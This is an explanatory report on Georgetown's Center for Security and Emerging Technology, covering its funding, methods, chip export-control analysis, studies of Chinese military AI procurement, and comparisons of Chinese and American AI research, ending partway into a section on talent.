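# Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on AI, China and national security

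## What CSET is, why it was founded and how it works

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, in Washington, D.C. Its researchers study how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence, affect national and international security, and write mainly for the American government. CSET opened in January 2019 with a five-year grant of $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Georgetown described it at its announcement as the largest centre for AI and policy in the United States.

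Much of CSET's work concerns China, and much of that concerns trade in computer hardware. An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to sell a listed item abroad, or to sell to a listed buyer or for a listed use. An AI chip is a processor specialised for the calculations that train and run AI systems. Early on, CSET's researchers asked where the most advanced chips come from and whether the United States could use export controls to limit China's access to them.

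### The founder and the grants

Jason Matheny, the founding director, had served as Assistant Director of National Intelligence and had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research organisation of the American intelligence agencies. He also sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Matheny told Georgetown University that demand for policy analysis of AI had "grown much faster than the supply", and that technologists and policymakers each tended to miss the details of the other's field.

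The people he hired partly explain the work that followed. Dewey Murdick, who ran data science, had held analytics posts at the Department of Homeland Security and IARPA. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, which works from public material. Ben Buchanan studied cybersecurity and statecraft. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy, CSET's funder, and then lived in Beijing to study Chinese AI. Critics of Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington later objected to ties of this kind.

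Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and, by its own records, $38.92 million over three years that August. Together with its earlier grant, these bring the total to about $102 million. Some reference works still print an older total of about $57 million, which leaves out both 2021 grants. CSET announced the August grant as $42 million, and The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported the same figure. That is about $3 million more than Open Philanthropy recorded, but the total exceeds $100 million with either figure.

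Open Philanthropy gave CSET far more than any other donor. When CSET (2023) listed its supporters after five years, Open Philanthropy was the only one in the category above $100 million, and the next category stopped at $6 million. That category included the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, which had given $2 million in November 2019 for a programme on AI and cybersecurity (Hewlett Foundation, *Georgetown University*).

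### What the funder wanted

Open Philanthropy's page on its first grant to CSET, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, gives the fullest account of why the center exists. The foundation filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, its heading for work to prevent catastrophe. It expected AI progress to benefit society overall, with some risk from misuse and unintended consequences.

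The foundation expected demands for government action to become more frequent if AI research kept moving quickly. Large funding decisions or new regulations could then greatly raise or lower the risks, depending on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. The foundation therefore thought it made sense to pay for good advice before officials needed it.

The foundation also thought that people in national security and foreign policy were "often overly focused on technological superiority", which it distinguished from security. It took the distinction from *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report that Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank.

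Danzig argued that each step towards military superiority tends to add complex systems to the world, and with them more chances to lose control. States usually want better weapons than everyone else for deterrence, because an enemy who expects to lose will not attack. But deterrence only affects intentions, so it cannot stop a system from failing on its own or two systems from interacting in a way neither designer planned. New military technology also spreads soon after someone invents it, often to states that spend less on safety. Danzig doubted that keeping "humans in the loop" would help much, and he expected it to help less over time.

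Besides accidents and sabotage, Danzig warned of what he called emergent effects, properties of a whole system that no single part has. His example was the First World War, which he saw as an emergent consequence of how states had adapted to new technology. Open Philanthropy applied the idea to advanced AI, classing some of its most important risks as accidents or emergent effects. The emergent effects it named were arms-race dynamics and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a state attacks early for fear of losing its weapons if it waits. It warned that single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such risks much worse.

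The part of this worry about the machines themselves belongs to AI safety, which is work to prevent AI systems from causing harm through failure, unintended behaviour or loss of control. CSET's introductory papers use the term more narrowly, for a branch of machine learning research that looks for the causes of unintended behaviour and develops tools to counter it. This narrower sense excludes arms races, since every machine in an arms race may work as its makers intended.

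Danzig accepted the reasons for seeking superiority and did not advise the United States to stop competing. But he asked the American military to plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks, and to design systems that fail gracefully. His hardest demand was that the United States work with its opponents on their safety, through shared reporting systems, common contingency plans, norms and treaties, because a pathogen or an AI system that another country releases by mistake may do damage in America. An adviser who accepts this can still recommend staying ahead of China, but has to weigh the added risk and keep some channel to Beijing open.

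On paper, the founding grant did not bind CSET very firmly to that view. CSET's three stated goals were to assess technology developments around the world, particularly in countries of interest to American policymakers; to produce reports and briefings with practical options; and to train people for policy jobs. Accidents and arms races do not appear in any of them. The foundation relied instead on CSET's people. It described Matheny as unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and expected "safety-conscious" advice from his team. The foundation was not a detached observer, since it had paid for outreach about Danzig's report, and CSET's staff reviewed the grant page before publication. The page is good evidence of what the funder hoped for but weak evidence of what CSET would do.

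Open Philanthropy saw several risks in the grant. Useful advice on emerging technology is hard to give, and the foundation conceded that the grant might be premature because people still understood the benefits and risks of advanced AI poorly. It also feared that CSET, by drawing attention to AI as a security matter, might bring regulation and heavy government involvement too early and do harm, though it believed that CSET shared its caution. If Matheny left, the foundation would need to reconsider its support. It made the grant anyway under its "hits-based" approach, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes.

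One of these worries came true when Matheny left in 2021, but the foundation kept funding CSET. The fear of regulating too soon fits poorly with CSET's later record, because its best-known contribution was to chip export controls, a strict form of government intervention.

### From a question to a briefing

CSET projects start with questions from policymakers and other leaders, or from staff who look for subjects on which more data would help someone decide, according to CSET's *Funding Policy*. Murdick told The Hoya that the large general grants gave researchers freedom to find the most important problems and enough time to reach insights "that are not easily available". A think tank funded by short contracts has less of this freedom because it must deliver what each contract specifies.

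An analyst then narrows the question and designs the project with data scientists, according to a CSET job advertisement. They look for open-source evidence, meaning publicly available records such as tenders, papers, patents and job data. Few people in Washington can read these records, because there are millions of them and many are in Chinese.

The data team, which Toner called the core of CSET's model in remarks that CSET published, makes the data usable. The team includes data scientists, software engineers, and survey and translation specialists. According to CSET's *Data*, they maintain more than 60 datasets and "clean, link, classify" the records in them. Cleaning removes errors and duplicates. Linking connects entries that belong to the same company or author, whose name may be spelled several ways. Classifying sorts documents by subject, using machine learning when there are too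 many to read. For one dataset on the cybersecurity workforce, the staff drew on more than 513 million LinkedIn profiles, according to CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

CSET also translates documents, most of them Chinese. By the end of 2023 it had translated 510 and put 192 of them online, including China's 14th Five-Year Plan and the industrial strategy "Made in China 2025". Each comes with a synopsis, a description of the source and notes on terminology, so that readers who don't know Chinese can judge how much weight to give it. People outside CSET can request translations. For large collections, the data team uses machine translation, which is quick and rough but good enough to identify the documents worth giving to a human translator.

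The analysts then interpret the data, and this step involves most of the judgement. Tenders can establish what an army tried to buy, but a person has to decide whether the purchase matters and what Washington should do about it. *Data Research Analyst*, another CSET job advertisement, describes the data research analyst as a "bridge" between the two teams. Drafts go through internal review before publication.

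Finally, CSET presents its findings to policymakers and the press. In 2023 it counted more than 50 reports, more than 300 briefings and eight testimonies, most of them before congressional committees. It also advertised more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers", but about half of those were press interviews and quotations. These figures measure activity. It is much harder to establish whether a briefing changed a decision, and CSET's annual reports, written partly for donors, are not a good source on that question.

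CSET's staff also take their knowledge of its research into government. Training people for policy jobs was one of its founding goals. By the time its funding passed $100 million, former employees had gone to the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress, and some had joined the Biden White House. Other staff were serving as fellows in the executive branch and Congress while still employed at CSET.

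CSET describes all this as analysis, and its *Funding Policy* rules out advocacy and lobbying. The same policy lets researchers publish their assessment of actions that would promote security interests, and in practice many reports end with recommendations. CSET has taken credit for these. Its report on 2023 noted that President Biden's executive order on American investment in Chinese technology reflected some policies that its researchers had recommended. Assessing an action can be close to advocating it. CSET can fairly claim to choose its questions and reach its conclusions independently, but it is still taking a position when it recommends a policy.

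In 2022 CSET launched the Emerging Technology Observatory, a free public website with interactive tools built on some of its data. The tools CSET lists include the Supply Chain Explorer, a guide to how advanced chips are made; the Map of Science, which groups the world's research papers into clusters; Scout, for finding Chinese-language writing on technology; AGORA, a collection of AI laws and standards; and PATHWISE, which charts technical talent by American region. A Map of Patents was in use by October 2026. Outsiders can use the tools to check some of CSET's claims, which few think tanks make possible.

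### Leadership, size and funders since 2021

Murdick succeeded Matheny in 2021 and led CSET until 2025. Toner took over as interim executive director on 2 September 2025, according to CSET. She still held the interim title when she testified before the Senate in April 2026, but by August CSET listed her as executive director.

Toner set out four priorities in CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), after a strategic review. She wants more work on the American and Chinese technology sectors, on responsible military and intelligence uses of AI, and on the security and governance of the most advanced systems. The fourth priority is Project ATLAS, which will use language models to extract and organise information from the world's scientific papers. CSET formed an advisory board in October 2025. One of its six founding members is Alan Estevez, a former Under Secretary at the Commerce Department, which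 administers the chip controls.

CSET has shrunk a little since 2023, when it had 63 full-time staff. By the summer of 2026, its *Our Team* page listed 49 people, not counting seven non-resident fellows or affiliates. About 13 of the 49 work on data, software, surveys or translation.

The larger change is in CSET's funding. The 2021 grants were to last through 2025, and Open Philanthropy does not appear among the donors whom CSET thanked for gifts made in 2025, although it remains by far the largest supporter over CSET's lifetime. The biggest donors of 2025 were Craig Falls, an individual, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, each with $1 million or more. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the Hewlett and Smith Richardson foundations were in the next tier. Apple and the defence contractor Leidos gave less than $100,000 each. Danzig himself gave a small sum, and so did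 Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, whose exports to China are restricted by American controls. Nvidia's gift was under $15,000, too small to buy much influence. Google's gift matters more, because CSET once depended on a single foundation with a declared interest in AI risk and now takes some of its largest gifts from a company that builds the technology it studies.

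## Supply-chain analysis and the case for chip export controls

A government that wants to limit another country's AI has little hope of controlling software, data or algorithms, because they cross borders too easily. Hardware is a better target, but controls on it work only if the chips that remain available are much worse than the ones withheld. CSET's argument therefore started with the cost of using inferior chips, which Saif Khan and Alexander Mann set out in the April 2020 CSET paper *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*.

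### Why older chips are a poor substitute

Chips calculate with transistors, tiny switches that run faster and use less energy as they shrink. From the 1960s to the 2010s, engineers doubled the number on a chip about every two years, a trend called Moore's law. General-purpose processors kept improving, and enormous sales gave their makers an advantage. Specialised chips gained ground when transistors became harder to shrink and demand for AI grew.

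AI calculations are mostly identical and independent, so an AI chip can do many at once, while a general-purpose processor does them largely in sequence. AI chips also use less precise numbers, which need fewer transistors, and have faster access to memory. Khan and Mann estimate that these chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than general-purpose processors. A thousandfold gain equals 26 years of Moore's law improvement in general-purpose processors.

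Older AI chips share the specialised design, but their transistors are larger and use more power. Khan and Mann estimated that this makes them at least ten times as costly to use as the newest ones. Training a leading system could cost $100 million in 2020, so the same work on older chips might have cost $1 billion. A rich state may still decide to pay that. The extra cost also matters mainly for very large systems, since a small program that steers a drone may run well enough on an old chip.

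### Where the chokepoints lie

Making an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps, spread across many countries. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, searched those steps for chokepoints, meaning inputs that advanced chip production needs and that only the United States and its allies supply. He considered a chokepoint more robust if the item is expensive and hard to copy, if making it takes know-how that engineers learn only by practice, and if few firms sell it. American firms had 96% of the market for chip design software, but Khan treated controls on Chinese chip designers' use of it as a fallback, partly because users can pirate software.

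Chipmaking equipment meets these conditions better, and lithography machines meet them best. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate to print circuits on a silicon wafer. The older type uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best DUV machines are called immersion machines because they print through a layer of water, and only Dutch and Japanese firms sold them in 2021. Newer machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print finer patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML buys mirrors and lasers from German firms and light sources from its American subsidiary, so Germany and the United States also have some control over EUV.

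The industry calls each generation of chip manufacturing a node and names it in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a newer node, and each new node packs in roughly twice as many transistors. Factories need immersion machines for mass production at 28 nm and below, and EUV machines at 5 nm. A government can therefore pick a node and withhold the machines needed for it.

Khan compared four possible thresholds. The middle columns of this table give the cost of the chips China could still make, relative to 5 nm chips, and the Chinese equipment purchases he projected for 2021.

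| Controls apply at and below | Cost relative to 5 nm chips | Equipment sales at stake in 2021 | Suppliers' lost margin over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | $9.6 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 28 nm | 13 times | $7.5 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 16 nm | 5 times | $1.1 billion | $0.92 billion |
| 5 nm | under 2 times | none | minimal |

The money columns start from Khan's projection that factories in China would spend $13.2 billion on equipment in 2021, with 8.2% of it, or $1.1 billion, going to lines at 16 nm or newer. American, Japanese and Dutch firms would receive 94% of the total, about $12.5 billion, and keep 45% of that, or $5.6 billion, after the direct cost of making the machines. Khan assumed two years of depressed sales, so a ban on equipment for every Chinese factory would cost these firms $11.2 billion. Lines at 16 nm or newer account for $920 million of that loss.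 He proposed that governments give the firms research funding equal to their losses, which would leave them no worse off.

Moving the threshold from 16 nm to 28 nm makes China's remaining chips 2.6 times as costly, but it costs the equipment makers almost seven times as much. A 28 nm control would probably not last as long either, because China was already developing its own 28 nm equipment and had made no comprehensive effort at 16 nm. Khan considered both thresholds more sustainable than 45 nm. The 16 nm option looked cheap partly because China had barely begun to build 16 nm factories, and the lost sales would grow in later years if China would otherwise have built more of them.

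### Withhold the machines, sell the chips

Khan wanted China to keep buying advanced chips from abroad, because dependence on imports gives suppliers leverage. He proposed that the United States and its allies refuse to sell chipmaking machines to Chinese factories. They would then deny chips to the Chinese military, supercomputing centres and human-rights violators, but keep selling to everyone else. He also suggested that sellers of AI chips report their exports, so that governments could act against buyers who develop AI unsafely.

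Khan treated machines and chips differently because he expected equipment makers, but not chip companies, to recover their lost sales. The world needs about the same number of chips wherever they are made, so if China builds fewer factories, other countries build more and buy the same machines. Chip companies would have no such replacement for their Chinese customers, who spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Khan warned that broad chip controls "could severely and irreparably harm" the American industry. China's subsidies to its own chip industry came to about $15 billion a year, far less than Chinese buyers spent on foreign chips.

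Khan also set two conditions for the equipment controls. First, officials should deny licences by default, because they usually approved them under case-by-case review. Second, countries should impose the controls only if every country that makes the equipment takes part. Khan pointed to American controls on satellites, after which foreign firms began serving the customers that American firms had to refuse.

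### How the October 2022 rules compare

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration announced controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, describes them in detail.

The rules on equipment followed Khan's advice closely. They required a licence, with a presumption of denial, for machines that make a type of transistor used in nearly all logic chips at 16 nm and below. They also covered memory chips, to which Khan had paid less attention. They blocked even some older equipment from going to the 14 nm line of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Khan had also discussed refusing equipment to any firm that owned a factory that advanced.

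The rules also restricted American components for Chinese equipment makers. *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a March 2021 CSET paper by Will Hunt, Khan and Dahlia Peterson, had recommended controls on such components, such as light sources and optics for lithography.

The rules on chips went much further than Khan had proposed, since he had wanted sales for peaceful commercial use to continue. They covered any chip that performed at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, a combination found in chips for large data centres. Licence applications again faced a presumption of denial, whoever the buyer was, so even an American company could not bring such chips to its own data centre in China.

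Khan's distinction between civilian and military buyers is hard to enforce if sellers cannot tell them apart. This is a serious objection to his plan, and CSIS gave it as a reason for the broader ban. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but the National University of Defense Technology kept building supercomputers with processors bought through shell companies. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" also gives the military access to the best commercial technology.

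The other departure was that Washington acted first and alone. Earlier in 2022, in *Preserving the Chokepoints*, CSET had advised against doing this with equipment controls. It noted that American firms could supply China from factories abroad, and that Applied Materials, one of the largest, did half its manufacturing in Singapore. Washington can restrict such sales through the foreign direct product rule, which requires an American licence for goods made abroad with American technology. But CSET warned that the rule gives foreign companies a reason to remove American technology from their products.

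The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls in 2023, but these left a large gap. According to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, the controls on advanced DUV machines covered only particular Chinese companies. Others could still buy them, and in 2024 ASML sold most of its immersion machines to China. Khan had ranked immersion machines with EUV machines as China's most important chokepoints, and he would have withheld them. He would also have allowed the sale of chips that the United States banned.

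### Did CSET cause the rules?

The similar advice on equipment is one reason to think so, and the careers of CSET's staff are another. Khan moved from CSET to the White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) covers two of his colleagues, using documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny, the founding director, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. He brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it. The news site Semafor called Buchanan one of the "key architects" of the chip restrictions.

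The Washington Examiner also reported an allegation of a conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, invested in the AI company Anthropic in early 2021, and Anthropic later supported the controls. Buchanan replied that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had taken direction only from Biden and senior White House officials. He added that Trump had used the same hiring law. His reply does not settle how much his work at CSET shaped his advice. Khan had published a paper on preserving the allied advantage in AI chips in December 2019, more than a year before Moskovitz invested, which counts against the idea that CSET's position served his investment. The newspaper conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them.

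Matheny's departure four months before the rules appeared is weak evidence about his influence, because officials may have worked on them for much longer. The earlier history of the controls is better evidence against a large role for CSET. In 2019, CSET's first year, the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China after pressure from the first Trump administration. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks called that restriction the "single most important export control" in the field and credited the first Trump administration with it (Fang, 2025, *China Faces 'Critical Chokepoint' in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says*). In 2020 Washington used the foreign direct product rule to stop factories abroad from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Members of Congress were also pressing the Commerce Department to blacklist Chinese firms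 faster.

By 2021, the government already had its main target and its main legal tool. CSET added a detailed account of which other machines mattered and at which node, and it supplied several of the people who could apply that account. It probably made the equipment controls more precise. It is less likely to have prompted the ban on civilian chip sales or the decision to act without allies, since its published advice opposed both.

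### The EUV forecast

In January 2021 Khan reported CSET's estimate that China would not develop commercial EUV machines, meaning ones fast and reliable enough for mass production, for at least a decade and might never succeed. ASML had taken ten years to reach that point after its first EUV sale in 2010. The forecast will be wrong if China develops such machines before 2031.

CSET returned to the subject in July 2025 with a study of the equipment market from 2019 to 2024. It found that China had gained almost nothing in lithography, where Dutch firms had 79% of sales and Japanese firms 17%. Chinese firms did much better with other machines. Their share rose by eight percentage points in tools that flatten wafers and from 2% to 7% in tools that deposit thin layers of material. It reached 11% in dry etching tools, which cut patterns into the wafer. Khan had predicted this pattern when he wrote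 that China's best prospects lay outside lithography.

But CSET warned that market share lags behind innovation and should not be used to judge what a company can build. The data also leave out machines that a conglomerate makes only for its own use. These limits are serious for a forecast about EUV, because a working prototype has no sales and so does not appear in market-share data.

*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has begun to produce its own immersion lithography machines. In 2020 the Chinese press had expected the first one in 2021 or 2022. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts the planned output at five machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML, and reports that China's EUV prototype had yet to make a chip. Huawei is paying for much of this work. *China's answer to ASML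 runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leading Chinese machine depends on lenses from Zeiss, ASML's German supplier.

In October 2026 the Chinese startup Langdao Silex demonstrated an EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, the company needs three to five more years, until 2029 to 2031, to commercialise it. A light source is also only one part of a lithography machine. The forecast has held so far and will probably hold to 2031, though by a smaller margin than the market data suggest.

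Khan had also expected that China might respond to controls by building more of its own equipment. CSET's 2025 study concluded that the controls had indeed "accelerated China's push", because factories that could not buy advanced foreign machines had more reason to buy Chinese ones and help develop them. This is a problem for CSET's earlier advice, because Hunt, Khan and Peterson had listed cooperation between Chinese factories and Chinese toolmakers among the things that would help China catch up. They had also noted that the toolmakers struggled to find willing partners, which the controls then helped to supply. Domestic machines made up about 35% of the equipment in Chinese factories in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. The domestic share of EUV equipment was still zero.

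CSET's researchers have also published their doubts in *Foreign Affairs*. In *The Limits of the China Chip Ban*, Dohmen, Feldgoise and Kupchan (2024) questioned how much the 2022 controls could achieve against China's military and its AI industry.

### Chip sales to China in late 2026

The October 2022 chip export controls have stayed in place under Trump, although he has changed how officials apply them. In May 2025 his Commerce Department dropped a separate rule, the AI diffusion rule, just before companies had to comply with it. The Biden administration had issued that rule in January 2025 to limit how many advanced chips most of the world's countries could buy. Press accounts sometimes suggest that Trump has abolished the controls themselves. The Washington Examiner, referring to the diffusion rule, wrote that his administration "rescinded the rule restricting chip exports".

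Trump's administration first tightened the controls. In April 2025 it stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the American limits, but it reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounted in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect on 13 January. Exporters of the H200 and similar chips still need a licence, but officials now decide case by case instead of presuming denial.

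That brings policy closer to Khan's advice on civilian sales, but the list of buyers does not fit it well, because Khan would have refused chips to firms that work with the Chinese military. By May 2026 officials had approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had applied to sell, according to records released by a House committee and reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon designates as Chinese military companies.

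In July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). This was partly because Beijing required its own import licences. It approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

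Sales then rose quickly and stopped. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether sales would resume. The US government had issued new export rules the day before. In early December the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Nvidia's representatives in private about the shipments.

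## Contracts, publications and workforce records: measuring Chinese AI and tracking talent

The dispute over chip sales depends partly on what the Chinese military buys and who supplies it. Some of this information is public, because the military advertises tenders to attract bids and then announces the winners. CSET researchers have collected tens of thousands of these notices.

### What the Chinese military buys

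In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy started with 66,207 notices from 30 March to 1 December 2020, of which 18,354 were public awards of equipment contracts, for items ranging from toilet seats to combat drones. They searched the contract names for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "learning", and found 523 contracts. They then removed 180 that had little to do with AI, which left 343, or 1.9% of the public awards.

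About a third of the 343 contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft. Another 63 were for intelligence and surveillance, 38 for maintenance and logistics, and 29 for information and electronic warfare. The authors counted most equipment the military described as "intelligent" and conceded that it was unclear how many of the vehicles used machine learning.

Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the Chinese military spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the American military. That is 1.9% of China's military equipment budget, which they put at about $86 billion. But the contracts that listed a price averaged only $240,000 and totaled about $49 million. The 1.9% is AI's share of the number of public contract notices, not of their value, and the estimate assumes that AI gets the same share of the whole equipment budget. They called their figure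 a floor because the most expensive projects are probably secret. That is plausible, but a few hundred small contracts cannot establish that the figure is a floor.

CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) searched the same records for AI chips and found 24 public contracts for 97 chips, nearly all designed by American companies such as Nvidia and Intel. It found no orders for high-end AI chips designed by Chinese companies such as Huawei's HiSilicon. The sample is tiny, and secret purchases may look different.

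The contracts were more useful for understanding how the chips reach the military, which often buys through intermediaries or buys finished AI systems from universities and private companies that can get American chips themselves. CSET concluded that a ban on sales to military buyers would probably not keep the chips out of military hands. This was another problem for Khan's plan to keep selling chips to civilian buyers. The authors suggested controls based on a chip's technical features, whoever the buyer is, provided that allies joined in. This moved CSET's advice closer to the rules Washington issued later that year, in October 2022, which set thresholds of this kind. They still rejected an embargo on chip exports to China because they shared Khan's fear for the American chip industry and expected an embargo to alienate partners.

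McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, looked at who wins the contracts. They used keywords and language models to find 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, and checked a subset of the results by hand. Of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership. These vendors won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions. State-owned companies took the most money, $242.9 million against the nontraditional vendors' $100.8 million, and their average contract was more than four times as large.

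One of the nontraditional vendors, Sichuan Tengden, sold a combat drone to the military's Rocket Force. This was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system. But two regional governments had invested heavily in Tengden, so a "nontraditional" company may still have close ties to the state. The authors acknowledged that many of the others almost certainly do.

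The winners also included universities with little known connection to defence. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, rates Chinese universities by the risk their military ties pose. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, 14 had a medium or low rating and eight had no rating. East China Normal University, which the institute rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles navigate.

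The number of AI-related notices also grew. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. They report a 16% increase, but the increase between those two counts is 20%.

Public tenders omit much of China's most important military procurement. About a quarter of the notices from 2020 were confidential or secret, and Fedasiuk and colleagues counted only public contracts. State-owned companies have usually received contracts for major weapons without open competition, so the public records probably overstate newcomers' importance in Chinese military procurement as a whole. McFaul and colleagues warned that their sample was not representative. They also found that all three groups won just over 60% of the contracts they bid on, but this may not mean that competition was fair, because the notices name only the three strongest bidders.

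A contract also doesn't prove that the equipment works or that soldiers use it well. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick questioned whether the Chinese military has enough skilled staff to build first-rate AI systems. He also thought its centralised command might hinder the use of AI to support decisions.

CSET has since turned to requests for proposals, which China's military publishes before it chooses a supplier. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 of them from 2023 and 2024. The military wanted tools to detect American ships and submarines, support targeting decisions and produce deepfakes. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the military was experimenting more than building large programmes.

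In April 2026, while Congress was considering tighter chip controls, McFaul and Bresnick argued for them in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, citing newer requests. They had found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware since 2023, including one in May 2025 from a military laboratory for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which American rules bar from China without a licence. Military units had also asked for AI models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained its models on American-designed chips, so chip sales to civilian companies can help the military indirectly.

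The requests are good evidence that some Chinese military units want American chips, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said the military "simply can't rely" on them. But many other notices require Chinese technology, and McFaul and Bresnick could not assess how many American chips the military uses.

### Papers and models

To study Chinese AI outside the military, CSET has relied heavily on research papers. Its Map of Science, which opened in October 2021, lets users find fast-growing subjects and see which countries work on them. CSET builds a network of papers linked by citations, and an algorithm then looks for groups of papers with many links to one another and few to the rest, rather than sorting them by a preset list of subjects.

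The algorithm is partly random, so two runs may put the same paper in different groups. To reduce this variation, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, the team sets aside papers with few citations and ignores links that make the groups change from run to run. It then breaks up any group with fewer than 50 papers and moves its papers to the groups they are most closely connected to. The papers set aside earlier are assigned to groups in the same way. This produces about 91,000 groups, drawn from a collection of more than 280 million publications.

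Until December 2025 the team grouped papers by citations alone. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explained that this put some papers on very different subjects in the same group because one happened to cite another. The team now also compares the wording of titles and abstracts. The map still leaves out papers that appear only in journals based in China, which is a serious gap in a tool that people use to study Chinese science.

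CSET's recent comparison of AI research in the two countries covers English-language papers from 2019 to 2024. The Emerging Technology Observatory counts a paper for a country if at least one author works there, so a joint paper counts for both.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 459,932 | 261,681 |
| Share of the world's AI papers | 25% | 14% |
| Citations per paper | 22.3 | 33.9 |
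| Share of the most-cited 10% | 33% | 24% |

China publishes the most AI papers and also has more of the most-cited ones than the United States. Its lead in highly cited papers is recent. CSET had found that China produced half as many of the top 5% of AI papers as the United States in 2010 and matched it in 2019. The average American paper is still cited more often, and about 16% of American papers reach the top 10%, compared with 13% of Chinese ones.

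Counting only papers with an English title or abstract probably understates China's output. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2026) republished an earlier CSET series that included Chinese-language papers. The version in Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) has the English restriction, so anyone who joins the two series may mistake a change in the counting rule for a change in Chinese research.

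Paper counts are a poor guide to who has the best AI models. Companies can keep their most valuable methods secret, and building a leading model also takes chips, data and engineering, which paper counts do not measure. In CSET's ranking of companies by AI papers published from 2019 to 2024, the State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, is above Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the strongest models, are not in the top ten.

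Direct tests of models put China slightly behind. Its leading model in late 2026 is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points at its launch, against 58 for the best American model, Claude Opus 5.5, according to the programmer Simon Willison. American companies have since released stronger models. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models by 4 December and that it had matched an American closed model within 93 days. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gave a similar gap.

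The best Chinese models are therefore about three or four months behind the best American ones that the public can use. The tests do not cover models that companies have not released. They also cannot show whether the chip controls worked, since nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls.

### Foreign graduates and American visas

CSET's advice on talent is based on the view that skilled people matter as much as hardware to national strength in AI. In its first year, CSET (2019) reported a worldwide shortage of AI talent. Its researchers then asked whether foreigners who train in the United States stay there.

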